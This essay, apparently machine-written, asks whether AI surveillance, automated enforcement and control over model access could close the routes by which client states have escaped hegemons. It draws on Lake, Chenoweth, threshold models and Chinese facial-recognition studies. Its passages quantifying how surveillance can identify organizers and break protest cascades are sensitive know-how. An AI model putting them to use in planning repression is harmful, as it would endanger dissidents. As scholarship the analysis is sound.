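# Whether AI-enabled enforcement would close the historical routes out of subordination

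## What subordination is and how states have left it

Subordination is a relationship in which a stronger state, the hegemon, can dictate or veto the major decisions of a legally separate state or territory. The subordinate state usually keeps its own flag, embassies and government, but that government holds office partly thanks to the hegemon's money, arms or troops, which makes it a client government. Rome managed much of its frontier through clients, Britain ruled a large part of India through local princes, and the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe through communist parties it had helped into power.

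States have escaped subordination by four main routes. Their people have risen in large protests and strikes (mass mobilization). Their soldiers or police have refused orders, stood aside or changed sides (security-force defection). A competing great power has protected and supplied them (rival sponsorship). The hegemon has decided that holding on costs more than it is worth (the cost of control). Every route depends at some point on people, such as organizers who plan without the police finding out, conscripts who will not shoot, and taxpayers who tire of paying for a distant garrison. AI systems can now do some of the watching, and machines some of the policing and fighting, which raises the question of whether the routes will stay open.

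### Who decides

A simple test of a state's subordination is who decides its defence, foreign policy, trade and choice of leaders. Subordination is usually a matter of degree. In *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003), the political scientist David Lake ranked security relationships by how much decision-making authority the weaker state has given up, from alliance, where it has given up none, to formal empire, where it has given up the most. Three relationships fall in between. In a sphere of influence, the stronger state limits whom the weaker one may cooperate with, as the United States did in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine. In a protectorate, the weaker state hands over its foreign affairs; Lake's example is the Federated States of Micronesia after 1986. In an informal empire, the stronger state also controls domestic matters that affect its security, but the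 weaker state still deals with other governments in its own name, as Eastern European states did during the Cold War.

Subordination here means anything from a sphere of influence upward, which includes cases as different as Finland after 1945 and British Kenya. Lake drew similar scales for economic and political control, and a state can rank high on one and low on another. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saudi Arabia's relationship with the United States was fairly hierarchical in security matters but not very hierarchical in economic ones. A state can also leave subordination only partly, as many French colonies in Africa did when they became independent in 1960 but kept a currency that the French treasury guaranteed.

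*Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) measures how subordinate other states were to the United States between 1950 and 2000. One security indicator is the number of US troops in a country relative to its population. Another is based on alliances that the country does not share with the United States, because these give it other partners to rely on. On the combined index, Panama was the most subordinate state in 1995. These measures are sensible for the twentieth century, but troop counts and treaty lists would not detect the subordination of a state whose ministries and power grid ran on a hegemon's AI models.

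Legal status is a poor guide to any of this. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four things that people mean by sovereignty:

- interdependence sovereignty, the ability to control what crosses the border;
- domestic sovereignty, the ability to govern effectively inside it;
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, which is the exclusion of outside authority;
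- international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states.

A subordinate state typically has recognition from other governments but not freedom from outside control. Other governments recognized communist Poland, yet for a time its minister of defence was a marshal in the Soviet army. *Hierarchy under anarchy* (Wendt and Friedheim 1995) treats East Germany in the same way, as a formal equal inside an informal empire. In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), described a milder version when he warned middle powers against bargaining one by one with a hegemon, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination".

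Krasner (2013), in *Recognition*, estimated that a quarter to a third of recognized states lack either effective government or autonomy. This figure does not measure how common subordination is, because it includes failed states that nobody controls and, on Krasner's definition, members of the European Union, which gave up autonomy by treaty.

The European case suggests that some subordination is partly voluntary. Lake reserves the word "hierarchy" for authority that the weaker side accepts as legitimate. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) found that states in such relationships spend significantly less on defence relative to the size of their economies. They appear to trade some sovereignty for protection. Krasner's categories of coercion and imposition cover the unwilling cases. Under coercion the target can refuse but will be worse off for it, and under imposition it is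 too weak to refuse at all. A study of exit has to include both willing and unwilling states, but the difference matters when interpreting the historical record, because a state that has stayed subordinate for fifty years may be unable to leave or may not want to.

### Two layers of control

A hegemon controls a subordinate state's people through a client government and seldom polices them directly. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes how a sympathetic group inside the weaker state adopts the stronger state's preferred policies in return for support. That support can be expensive, as Fordham notes in a review of the book, and the client may drag its patron into unwanted conflicts. The domestic faction that loses out also has good reason to resent the stronger state.

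A small model in Lake (2020), *How to Run an Empire*, makes the two layers visible. Policy lies on a line from 0, the local opposition's favourite point, to 1, the hegemon's. Without help, the allied group moves policy to

x = λπ,

where π is the effort the group puts in and λ is its leader's competence. With the hegemon's support, policy moves to

x = λ(π + γ).

The new term γ is what the hegemon pays the client government. It consists of a transfer of resources that the client uses to suppress domestic opponents and a side payment that induces it to make further concessions. A hegemon is more likely to rule this way when γ is lower.

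AI surveillance would mainly reduce the resources a government needs to suppress its opponents, which might weaken a hegemon's control over its clients. A client government that can suppress its opponents more easily has less need of a patron and is freer to refuse instructions. In a talk reported by Clark University, Lake described an older form of this tension. He said Washington wanted legitimate states but also wanted weak rulers who needed American help to stay in power, and could not have both. His example of a weak ruler was Hamid Karzai in Afghanistan. A hegemon that gives a client tools for easier repression therefore has a strong motive to keep some control over them.

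A patron can also threaten its client. Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, model a government that relies on a local agent to prevent riots and protests because the agent is better placed to do it. The government can intervene with force, but this harms both sides. *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations* makes a similar argument about great powers, which prop up the regimes they like and threaten to remove leaders. For the threat to work, the patron has to know what its client is doing. Sylvan and Majeski (2003), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, treat this oversight as the defining feature of a client and call it surveillance, by which they mean military attachés and embassy cables.

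An exit can begin at either layer. In Iran it began at the bottom, when strikes and demonstrations in 1978 and early 1979 brought down the Shah, whom Washington had backed since the 1950s. In Egypt it began at the top, when President Anwar Sadat, whose army depended on Soviet weapons, expelled the Soviet military advisers in 1972 without an uprising forcing him to. Historians of empire have long known that an exit can begin at the top. *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues) credits Ronald Robinson with the argument that local collaborators helped to create, preserve and eventually dissolve empires.

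Egypt also shows why exits must be counted carefully. Sylvan and Majeski date its start as an American client to 1976, and a change of patron is an exit only to the extent that the new patron dictates less than the old one did.

### The four routes

Mass mobilization acts on the lower layer by making the population ungovernable, so that the client government falls or gives way. Whether the state then leaves the hegemon's control depends on how the hegemon responds. In East Germany, the strikes and marches of June 1953 ended when Soviet tanks arrived. When mass protests began again in the autumn of 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the government collapsed within weeks.

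Security-force defection also works on the lower layer, since the client government rules through its soldiers and police. In July 1958 Iraq's pro-British monarchy ordered troops to Jordan, but they overthrew it as they passed through Baghdad. Iraq left the British-sponsored Western alliance the following year. Defection and mobilization often occur together. In Iran, the strikes weakened the monarchy, which fell in February 1979 after the army declared itself neutral.

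Rival sponsorship acts mainly on the upper layer, because it gives a government that wants to disobey another source of support. After Cuba's revolution of 1959, the United States cut off trade and in 1964 won mandatory sanctions from the Organization of American States, but Soviet oil, arms and sugar purchases kept the new government in power. Krasner concludes from such cases that imposition is very unlikely when the major powers pursue opposing policies, because even a weak target can find outside support. Imposition has worked where the great powers agreed among themselves or accepted each other's spheres of influence. A rival can also act on the lower layer by arming the opposition to a client government.

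The cost of control is also part of the upper layer, though trouble in the layer below usually raises it. Between 1946 and 1976 the European powers gave independence to all their large colonies in Africa and Southeast Asia. *Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism* argues that as colonial populations grew, so did the returns from illegally taking the profits of colonial companies, until the colonies became a net burden. Krasner likewise says that the net returns from direct rule were negative for most colonizing states by the end of the 1950s. But a hegemon that finds one form of control too expensive may switch to a cheaper one. Sylvan and Majeski argue that France, and to a lesser degree Britain, turned colonies into clients during decolonization.

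### What AI would have to remove

AI-enabled enforcement consists of three instruments. AI surveillance uses software to recognize faces, read messages and pick out suspects on a scale that no human staff could handle. Automated enforcement replaces people with machines in carrying out sanctions, policing or armed force. Control of access to AI models gives the hegemon leverage over a state that depends on foreign systems, because the hegemon or a company under its jurisdiction can withdraw or degrade them.

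Dependence of this last kind already worries governments. Carney said that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). Buying a "sovereign" AI system may not help. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the products that firms now sell to governments under that label with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive land rights in the Middle East. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource, while the AI companies present themselves as supplying one. But the AI companies may well have more leverage as suppliers, because they can cut off a government's access.

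Each instrument threatens particular steps in each route:

| Exit route | Step AI surveillance would remove | Step automated enforcement would remove | Step control of access to models would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization | Organizers plan before the police find out | Crowds outnumber the police | Protesters organize with the help of foreign AI tools |
| Security-force defection | Officers sound one another out in secret | Soldiers decide whether to shoot | Mutineers keep their AI-run weapons working |
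| Rival sponsorship | The client government talks to the rival in secret | Arms and supplies get across the border | The rival replaces what the hegemon withdraws |
| Cost of control | The bill for informers and analysts mounts | Casualties turn the hegemon's public against the commitment | The hegemon has to pay for a garrison to make its threats credible |

These are hypotheses, and some look much stronger than others. Automated enforcement directly threatens the defection route, because machines have no family ties to protesters. The hypothesis that protesters need a hegemon's AI tools is far weaker, since crowds managed without them in 1989. Surveillance and automated enforcement mainly affect the lower layer, while access to models matters most on the upper one. Easier repression would by itself weaken a hegemon's hold over a well-equipped client, but the client's need for access to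 models could maintain it.

The exit rate is the probability per year that a subordinate state regains control of its decisions, and each route out of subordination contributes part of that probability. A route is closed when its contribution falls close to zero, so a route can become harder without closing. For example, if organizers once needed two attempts to bring down a client government and now need five, mass mobilization has become harder but is still open.

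The closing of a route would be hard to observe because exits are rare. Sylvan and Majeski's partial list of American clients since 1898 names nearly seventy states and marks an end for only six: China in 1949, Cuba in 1959, Ethiopia in 1974, South Vietnam and Lebanon in 1975, and Liberia in the mid-1980s. The count is certainly too low, since the list gives no end date for Iran, and the definition of a client is loose enough to include Sweden and Canada, which had little to escape from. Even so, if exits are anywhere near that rare, ten years without one would be very weak evidence that a route had closed.

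No hegemon yet holds a state subordinate mainly through AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Most of what researchers know about AI surveillance comes from governments watching their own citizens. This evidence applies fairly well to the lower layer, where a client government polices its population much as any other authoritarian government does, though it may have fewer trained staff, worse data and a public that regards it as a foreign creation. It is a poor guide to the upper layer, where the hegemon has to watch and discipline another government with its own ministries, diplomats and friends abroad. Better evidence for that layer comes from the history of patrons and clients and from what happens when a state depends on foreign technology.

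## How mass mobilization works and where surveillance could stop it

Mass mobilization is the best documented of the four routes, because researchers have spent almost two decades counting the campaigns that tried it. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth listed 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that sought to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 relied mainly on unarmed methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts, and 303 were armed. A campaign counts as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak.

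| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success (completed campaigns, 1900–2019) | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65% in the 1990s. It then fell, even as the number of new nonviolent campaigns rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) dates the start of the decline to 2001, using a dataset of 389 campaigns that ends in 2013. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, more recently reported that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers a narrower group of movements, so it does not show how much the overall success rate has fallen since 2019.

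*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) made the field's best-known claim, that nonviolent campaigns were about twice as effective as armed ones. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the book's regressions and found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) found that the book had misreported some results, and concluded that cross-national data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns have a substantial advantage. Chenoweth's website has carried an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026.

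For the study of exits, the undercount that worries Dworschak matters more than whether unarmed campaigns beat armed ones. Police can crush a nonviolent movement so early that nobody records it, while an armed revolt usually makes the news. If 30 failures went unrecorded for every 100 recorded campaigns, the true success rate would be 39% instead of 51%. Surveillance would worsen the undercount, because a movement that police stop at the planning stage never enters the data as a failure. The only trace would be a shortage of new campaigns, which had not appeared up to 2019.

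### Campaigns against a foreign power

Chenoweth's totals mix campaigns against a home government with campaigns against a foreign one. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of the 2011 book, separates them for 323 campaigns up to 2006. Nonviolent methods had a large advantage over violent ones against home governments, but only a slight one in campaigns over territory, such as those against occupation. No nonviolent secession campaign succeeded, and only four of 41 violent ones did. Most subordinate states are already legally separate, so the occupation figures fit them better, but the secession record suggests poor odds for territories that the stronger power regards as its own.

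One difficulty with mass mobilization is that it requires many people. In *Choosing Tactics*, Cunningham (2023) studied movements for self-determination, which often represent small populations inside a larger state. Only about 4% of them used mass nonviolent campaigns, while nearly 75% used smaller actions such as sit-ins and hunger strikes. These smaller actions raised the chance of concessions, which Cunningham attributes to the foreign sympathy and pressure they attract. The concessions were mostly partial, such as language rights or a regional parliament.

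Another difficulty is the social distance between a movement and the people ordered to suppress it. Soldiers and officials may hesitate to hurt people who resemble their own families, but that hesitation is weaker across a border. In their 2008 article "Why Civil Resistance Works", which shares its title with their later book, Stephan and Chenoweth concede in a footnote that differences of language, religion and culture could reduce a movement's leverage, a point they credit to the peace researcher Johan Galtung.

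East Timor shows how a movement can get around both problems. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its campaign against the armed resistance had killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 a network of young activists called the Clandestine Front organized unarmed protests, often timed to the visits of foreign dignitaries. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred protesters in the capital, Dili, and a British cameraman filmed the killings. The movement then carried its protests into Indonesia, where it found allies. An economic crisis and an uprising removed Indonesia's president, Suharto, in 1998. His successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80% of voters chose independence. The Timorese did not cause the economic crisis, which weakens the case as evidence for mobilization. But by then they had made Indonesians and foreign governments care about the territory.

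A campaign that wins at home may also fail to free its country from a foreign power. In February 2014 Ukrainian protesters drove out a Russian-backed president, which would count as a success under Chenoweth's definition. Russia then seized Crimea and fuelled a war in the east. Success rates for campaigns therefore overstate how often subordinate states have left a hegemon's control.

### Why campaigns have been losing

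The falling success rate is the obvious place to look for signs that AI surveillance is already closing this route. In the 2020 essay, Chenoweth considered three external explanations: more entrenched regimes, governments that had learned from earlier uprisings, and the retreat of the United States from promoting democracy. Chenoweth thought that governments might well have become better at resisting movements, but attributed the decline mostly to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements relied on street demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice, and neglected general strikes, which take planning and do more damage. Social media helped them gather crowds but left them without organizations that could negotiate or hold out for months. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of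 the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and the violence gave governments an excuse for repression.

*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a later paper by a graduate student, partly supports this. It compared campaigns from before and after 2000 and found that the later ones mobilized fewer people and used their leverage less effectively.

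Chenoweth's emphasis had shifted by 2025. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025), a keynote published that April, argued that the cause of movements' failures was probably systemic, because armed and unarmed campaigns were both losing more often, and that governments had become better at defeating movements in general. Governments train soldiers to distrust protesters, flood the news with propaganda, jail selected people instead of shooting into crowds, and split movements from within. Chenoweth sees AI at work mainly in the last three. The abstract of Chenoweth's workshop report from the same year also attributes the decline in success at least partly to changes in technology.

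The argument from a common cause is not very strong. Chenoweth's figures show armed campaigns becoming less successful since the 1970s and nonviolent ones only since the 2000s, so the two declines may have different causes. The nonviolent decline also began well before AI surveillance was in wide use. However, the 2020 explanation does not rule out surveillance as a cause, because some of the changes inside movements could be effects of what governments did. People who expect the police to identify them are more likely to stay at home, and low turnout would then appear in the data as a weakness of the movement. My best guess is that AI's share of the decline before 2020 was small, but its share since then is still unclear.

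### How a protest grows

Participation is hard to predict because people under a repressive government hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing views one doesn't privately hold for fear of the consequences of honesty. When most people do it, a government can look popular while most of its citizens want it gone. Each of them sees the others publicly supporting the government and concludes that few would join in resisting it.

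In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 goes out alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 are protesting.

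Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 1 the night before. The first protester still goes out, but everyone else needs to see at least two people, so the protest ends with one. The other 99 people have the same opinions as before. If the police had instead arrested the person with threshold 50, the protest would have grown to 50 people. An arrest shrinks the protest most when it removes someone who would have joined early.

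This example is deliberately fragile, with only one person at each threshold. If there were two at each, two people would start the protest, and arresting one person with threshold 1 would not stop it, because the other would still join. To stop the protest at two people, the police would have to arrest all four people with thresholds of 1 or 2. Arresting both starters would be easier, if the police knew who they were.

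The standard case is Leipzig in the autumn of 1989. Several thousand people marched after Monday prayers at the Nikolai Church on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and well over 200,000 on 23 October. By then East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, had resigned, and on 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), an interview published by the economist Paul Krugman, Chenoweth used Kuran's idea to explain how quickly this happened. Someone who sees a full square from their window, she said, learns that the government is weak and that everyone else has learned it too.

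East Germany suggests that surveillance alone does not prevent uprisings. The Stasi secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. It knew many of the Leipzig activists by name and had arrested some of them in September. But the marchers hardly needed secret organizers, because everybody knew the time and place. Their thresholds for joining had also fallen for reasons outside the Stasi's control. Thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, and Moscow had signalled that it would no longer rescue its client governments.

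In any subordinate state, people deciding whether to march have to consider the hegemon's troops as well as the client government's police. A hegemon that crushes one uprising can raise the threshold for joining a protest in all its other clients, and one that visibly holds back can lower it everywhere, as Moscow did in 1989.

### What surveillance does to the chain

Surveillance can break the chain by deterring people or by identifying them. Deterrence raises thresholds, because someone who expects the police to recognize every face will want a bigger crowd to hide in before joining. Identification lets the police remove organizers and early joiners before others can follow them.

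The effect of deterrence can be abrupt. If every threshold doubles in the crowd with two people at each threshold, the thresholds become 0, 2, 4 and so on. Two people start, the two with threshold 2 join them, and the protest still grows to its full size. If every threshold triples, the next people need to see three protesters and only two are out, so the protest ends there. A government could therefore tighten surveillance for years with little visible effect and then find that protests had almost stopped. Real thresholds are less regular and nobody can measure them directly, so it would be difficult to know in advance how much surveillance that would take.

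For identification, suppose that a movement has n organizers, that the police catch each of them independently with probability d, and that any one of them could start a protest alone. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − dⁿ.

| Chance of catching each organizer | 10 organizers | 100 organizers | 1,000 organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
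| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a movement has ten organizers, raising each one's chance of being detected from 90% to 99% cuts the chance that at least one escapes from about two in three to one in ten. A human secret police could hardly reach 99%, but software that reads every message and tracks every phone might come closer. A movement can compensate by adding organizers, since having ten times as many roughly offsets a tenfold fall in each one's chance of escape.

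Assuming that organizers are caught independently overstates the chance that at least one escapes. Organizers know one another and often use the same messaging service, so one seized phone can expose all of them. In the extreme case, where they are all caught or all escape together, 90% detection leaves a 10% chance that anyone escapes, however many organizers there are. However, a group that escapes intact can carry out its whole plan, while a single remaining organizer may be unable to do much.

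Governments can also limit what people learn about other protesters. Chenoweth describes in the 2025 keynote how the regime in Myanmar shut off the internet after the coup so that people could not organize on Facebook. It restored access when it wanted news of its cruelty to spread, then cut access again. In terms of the threshold model, people learned how dangerous protest was without learning how many others were protesting.

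Movements can use AI too. Chenoweth suggests that it could help them spot security threats, map a regime's supporters and test plans before anyone takes a risk. In Russia in 2018, activists used an algorithm to search video from polling stations and found hundreds of cases of ballot-stuffing. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Lian and Cebul, 2026) reports on a second workshop about such uses. But a movement that enters its plans into a commercial system has to trust whoever runs it, and in a subordinate state that may be a company that answers to the hegemon.

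### Too many suspects

A government that searches a whole population for a few organizers will mostly flag people who are not organizers. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million people are organizers, and the system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organizers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred flagged people would be an organizer.

This used to be a serious limit because officers had to read the files. Spending half a working day on each, about 230 officers would need a year to read all 101,000. That is a lot of work for an ordinary police force, though a country of 10 million with as many secret police per head as East Germany would have had about 55,000 officers. If an AI system could review each file for a dollar, the total cost would be about $100,000.

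Adding AI reviewers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent of the first system's. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 980 organizers and 1,000 innocent people flagged, and a third would leave about 970 organizers and 10 innocent people. But repeated checks of the same records tend to repeat the same mistakes. A choir leader who messages hundreds of people and books halls may resemble an organizer in every state record. If that were true of one in ten of the people wrongly flagged, 10,000 of them would still be flagged after any number of reviews. AI can remove the shortage of reviewers, but telling these people apart from organizers would take evidence that isn't in the records, such as an informer's report or the results of a home search. AI also cannot easily identify someone who will become an organizer next month but has done nothing yet.

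A ruthless government may be willing to block 101,000 people from travelling, or send each of them a warning, even though nearly all are innocent. This would still deter organizers, because an organizer would face a 99% chance of punishment and a bystander only 1%. But it would give about 100,000 innocent people and their families a new grievance. More accurate review would let the government punish selectively instead, which Chenoweth counts among the methods that make repression less likely to backfire.

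A foreign hegemon's surveillance systems may perform worse in a language and culture for which they have little training data. A false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% would mean about 500,000 wrong flags. But the hegemon may also care less about the resentment these cause, since the client government is the one that has to deal with it.

### What frightened people hide

The more a ruler frightens people into staying off the streets, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Citizens praise the government in surveys, local officials report good news, and informers tell their handlers what they want to hear. Kuran noted that when pollsters later asked East Germans whether, a year beforehand, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The Stasi could therefore hardly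 have learned that it was coming by asking them.

AI might ease the dilemma by relying less on what people say. Purchases, movements and reading habits are harder to fake than a survey answer, and software can examine them for a whole population. But the software would need examples of real dissent to learn from, and frightened people rarely show any. People who know what the system watches for will also start to falsify their behaviour. The deeper problem, under the threshold model, is that a ruler who knew every citizen's private opinion would still need to know how many others had to act before each citizen would join them, and many people do not know this about themselves until they face the choice.

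A hegemon also has to deal with concealment by the client government, which supplies much of its information. In the 1970s the United States limited its contacts with Iran's opposition to avoid offending the Shah. In August 1978 the CIA concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, and the monarchy fell six months later. A hegemon with direct access to a client's surveillance data would depend less on what the client tells it. But frightened citizens would still hide their views, and the client might edit the data.

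### Strikes and the loss of labour

Large crowds show a government that it is unpopular, and strikes deprive it of something it needs. In Iran in late 1978, striking oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a fraction of that, and the state lost most of its income. Sometimes the threat of a strike is enough. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the trade unions threatened a general strike. In the interview with Krugman, Chenoweth credits this threat with persuading the generals and others around the president that the plan would fail. Parliament had also voted within hours to end martial law, so it is uncertain how much the unions' threat contributed.

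Strikes have advantages over marches where surveillance is heavy. People who stay at home avoid the cameras in the streets, and the police cannot easily arrest a whole workforce because that would also stop production. But an employer knows who didn't come to work, and a strike usually takes longer to organize than a demonstration, which gives the police more time to find the organizers.

Automation could weaken strikes even if surveillance did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have had to give some weight to their people's interests because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI systems did most of the work and their profits paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less when its citizens refused to cooperate. Unions would lose leverage because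 employers could use AI instead of workers.

Their historical precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers and tend to be more independent of their citizens. The Shah's Iran is a partial exception, because it was a rentier state and its oil workers helped bring it down. Oil had made the state less dependent on most Iranians but more dependent on a few tens of thousands of them. Partial automation could similarly give a great deal of leverage to the technicians who keep the power grid and data centres running. They would lose it only if machines, or replacements from abroad, could do their jobs too.

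A government facing a strike has to replace the strikers before it runs out of money or food, which may mean within weeks. An economy that could automate its ports over ten years is therefore still vulnerable to a dockers' strike today. Many client governments rule poor countries where wages are low and machines are expensive, so employers there may automate later than those in the hegemon's economy.

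### When the hegemon never needed local workers

Kulveit and colleagues are writing about governments and their own citizens. Their argument applies to a subordinate state only as far as those in power depended on local labour to begin with. Britain did in India, where local taxpayers, clerks and soldiers sustained its rule. If Britain could have automated this work, it would have had much less to fear from Indian noncooperation. But automation would not have removed Gandhi's other source of pressure. According to Chenoweth, his strategy relied on the British public seeing colonial troops assault peaceful demonstrators and finding it intolerable.

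Other hegemons want a military base, a buffer against a rival or a vote at the United Nations, none of which requires many local workers. Syria dominated Lebanon for years without needing Lebanese labour, and hundreds of thousands of Syrians worked in Lebanon. After the murder of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February 2005, huge crowds in Beirut demanded that Syria leave, and the last Syrian troops withdrew in April. Pressure from the United States, France and Saudi Arabia helped the crowds succeed. The movement had never relied on withholding labour from Syria, so automation would hardly have weakened it.

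People's labour can still give them leverage over the client government, unless someone else funds it. Before 2021, foreign grants covered about three quarters of public spending in Afghanistan, so a tax strike by Afghans would have done limited damage. A client government funded by its patron already resembles a rentier state, so its people have less leverage for automation to remove.

Bahrain in 2011 is a rough example of what happens when a client state can also replace its workers. Its monarchy hosts an American naval base and relies largely on oil and gas revenue, and foreigners hold most of the country's jobs. When protests broke out, the unions called a general strike. Employers dismissed thousands of strikers, Saudi troops arrived to support the monarchy, and the movement failed. The troops and the oil money make it impossible to say how much the foreign workforce mattered, but the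 strikers were clearly easier to replace than Iran's oil workers had been.

In Hong Kong, hospital workers went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the new coronavirus. The local government needed them badly and, as Chenoweth notes, closed all but three of the checkpoints. Beijing did not depend on these workers, and at the end of June it imposed a national-security law on the territory despite renewed protests.

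## What has been measured about digital surveillance and protest

Governments tend to buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. A heavily watched city may therefore have more protests than an unwatched one even if the equipment reduces protest, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. Researchers have partly addressed this problem, mostly with data from China, where police have used facial recognition since the mid-2010s and the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts.

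### Facial recognition and the weather

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched about 28,000 contracts that Chinese police and other security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms with 9,267 reported episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police responded by buying more facial recognition, with purchases rising by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

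They therefore asked whether AI weakens the effect of something that influences unrest but that no police force controls, namely the weather. The inference has three steps:

1. An algorithm searched 18 daily weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China predicted much more. Thunder on such days was the most useful predictor.
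2. These predictors gave each prefecture an expected amount of unrest for each quarter, which did not depend on anything its own police had done.
3. The researchers then checked whether the same expected unrest led to less actual unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

Police AI weakened the link between expected and actual unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, when expected unrest rose by one standard deviation, actual unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, actual unrest rose by 0.69, about a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the rise by more than half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

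AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, and the result hardly changed after allowing for differences in income, government revenue and police hiring. This suggests the result did not arise just because the prefectures buying AI were richer or better run.

Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not close to random, and a prefecture that made them may also have begun jailing organizers or paying off complainants. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Only a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott.

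The result also applies more to surges in unrest than to its usual level. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost the same amount of unrest as others. Those with more of both AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because their governments had bought the equipment in anticipation. A ruler may care most about the surges. But the result counts as a narrowing in the terms used for exit routes, because it would take a stock of AI about four standard deviations above average to cancel the weather's effect completely, if the estimates held at that level.

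### What cameras do on their own

For *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, researchers used image-recognition software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 places in China. They compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and recorded which cities had bought facial recognition.

Cameras reduced protest only in the most intensely watched spots, and only within 200 metres. Some protests appear to have moved to areas between 200 and 400 metres away, and cameras had no effect beyond that. The number of cameras in a city was not reliably related to its total number of protests, but cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest.

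Identification explains this pattern better than deterrence does. If being watched were enough to keep people at home, cities with more cameras should have had fewer protests, but people seem to have moved their protests a street or two away. Facial recognition lets the police identify an organizer and find them before the next protest. It needs pictures from cameras, which would explain why the two work best together.

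Identification can also frighten people. According to Amnesty International's *Die Polizei identifiziert friedliche Demonstrierende mit Gesichtserkennungstechnologie*, Moscow police visited the homes of dozens of activists in the days after an April 2021 rally for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Protesters had previously been fairly safe once they got home. If people in Chinese cities know that the police can do the same, fewer protests could reflect fear rather than the arrest of organizers in advance. Records of police visits and arrests before planned protests would help to distinguish the two explanations.

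The link between facial recognition and fewer protests is also only an association, because cities chose whether to buy the technology. If they bought it after unrest, as Beraja and colleagues found, cities with facial recognition would tend to be more prone to protest than others, and the true effect would be larger than the association suggests. But a city that buys after a year with unusually many protests will probably see fewer the next year anyway, which would make the effect look larger than it is. The study's agreement with *AI-tocracy* makes its finding somewhat more credible, though both rely on procurement records, which don't show how well the police used what they bought.

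Cameras do seem to deter crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. They used the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers to separate the effect of the cameras from the reasons for installing them. The contrast with protest makes sense because protesters, unlike thieves, usually want an audience.

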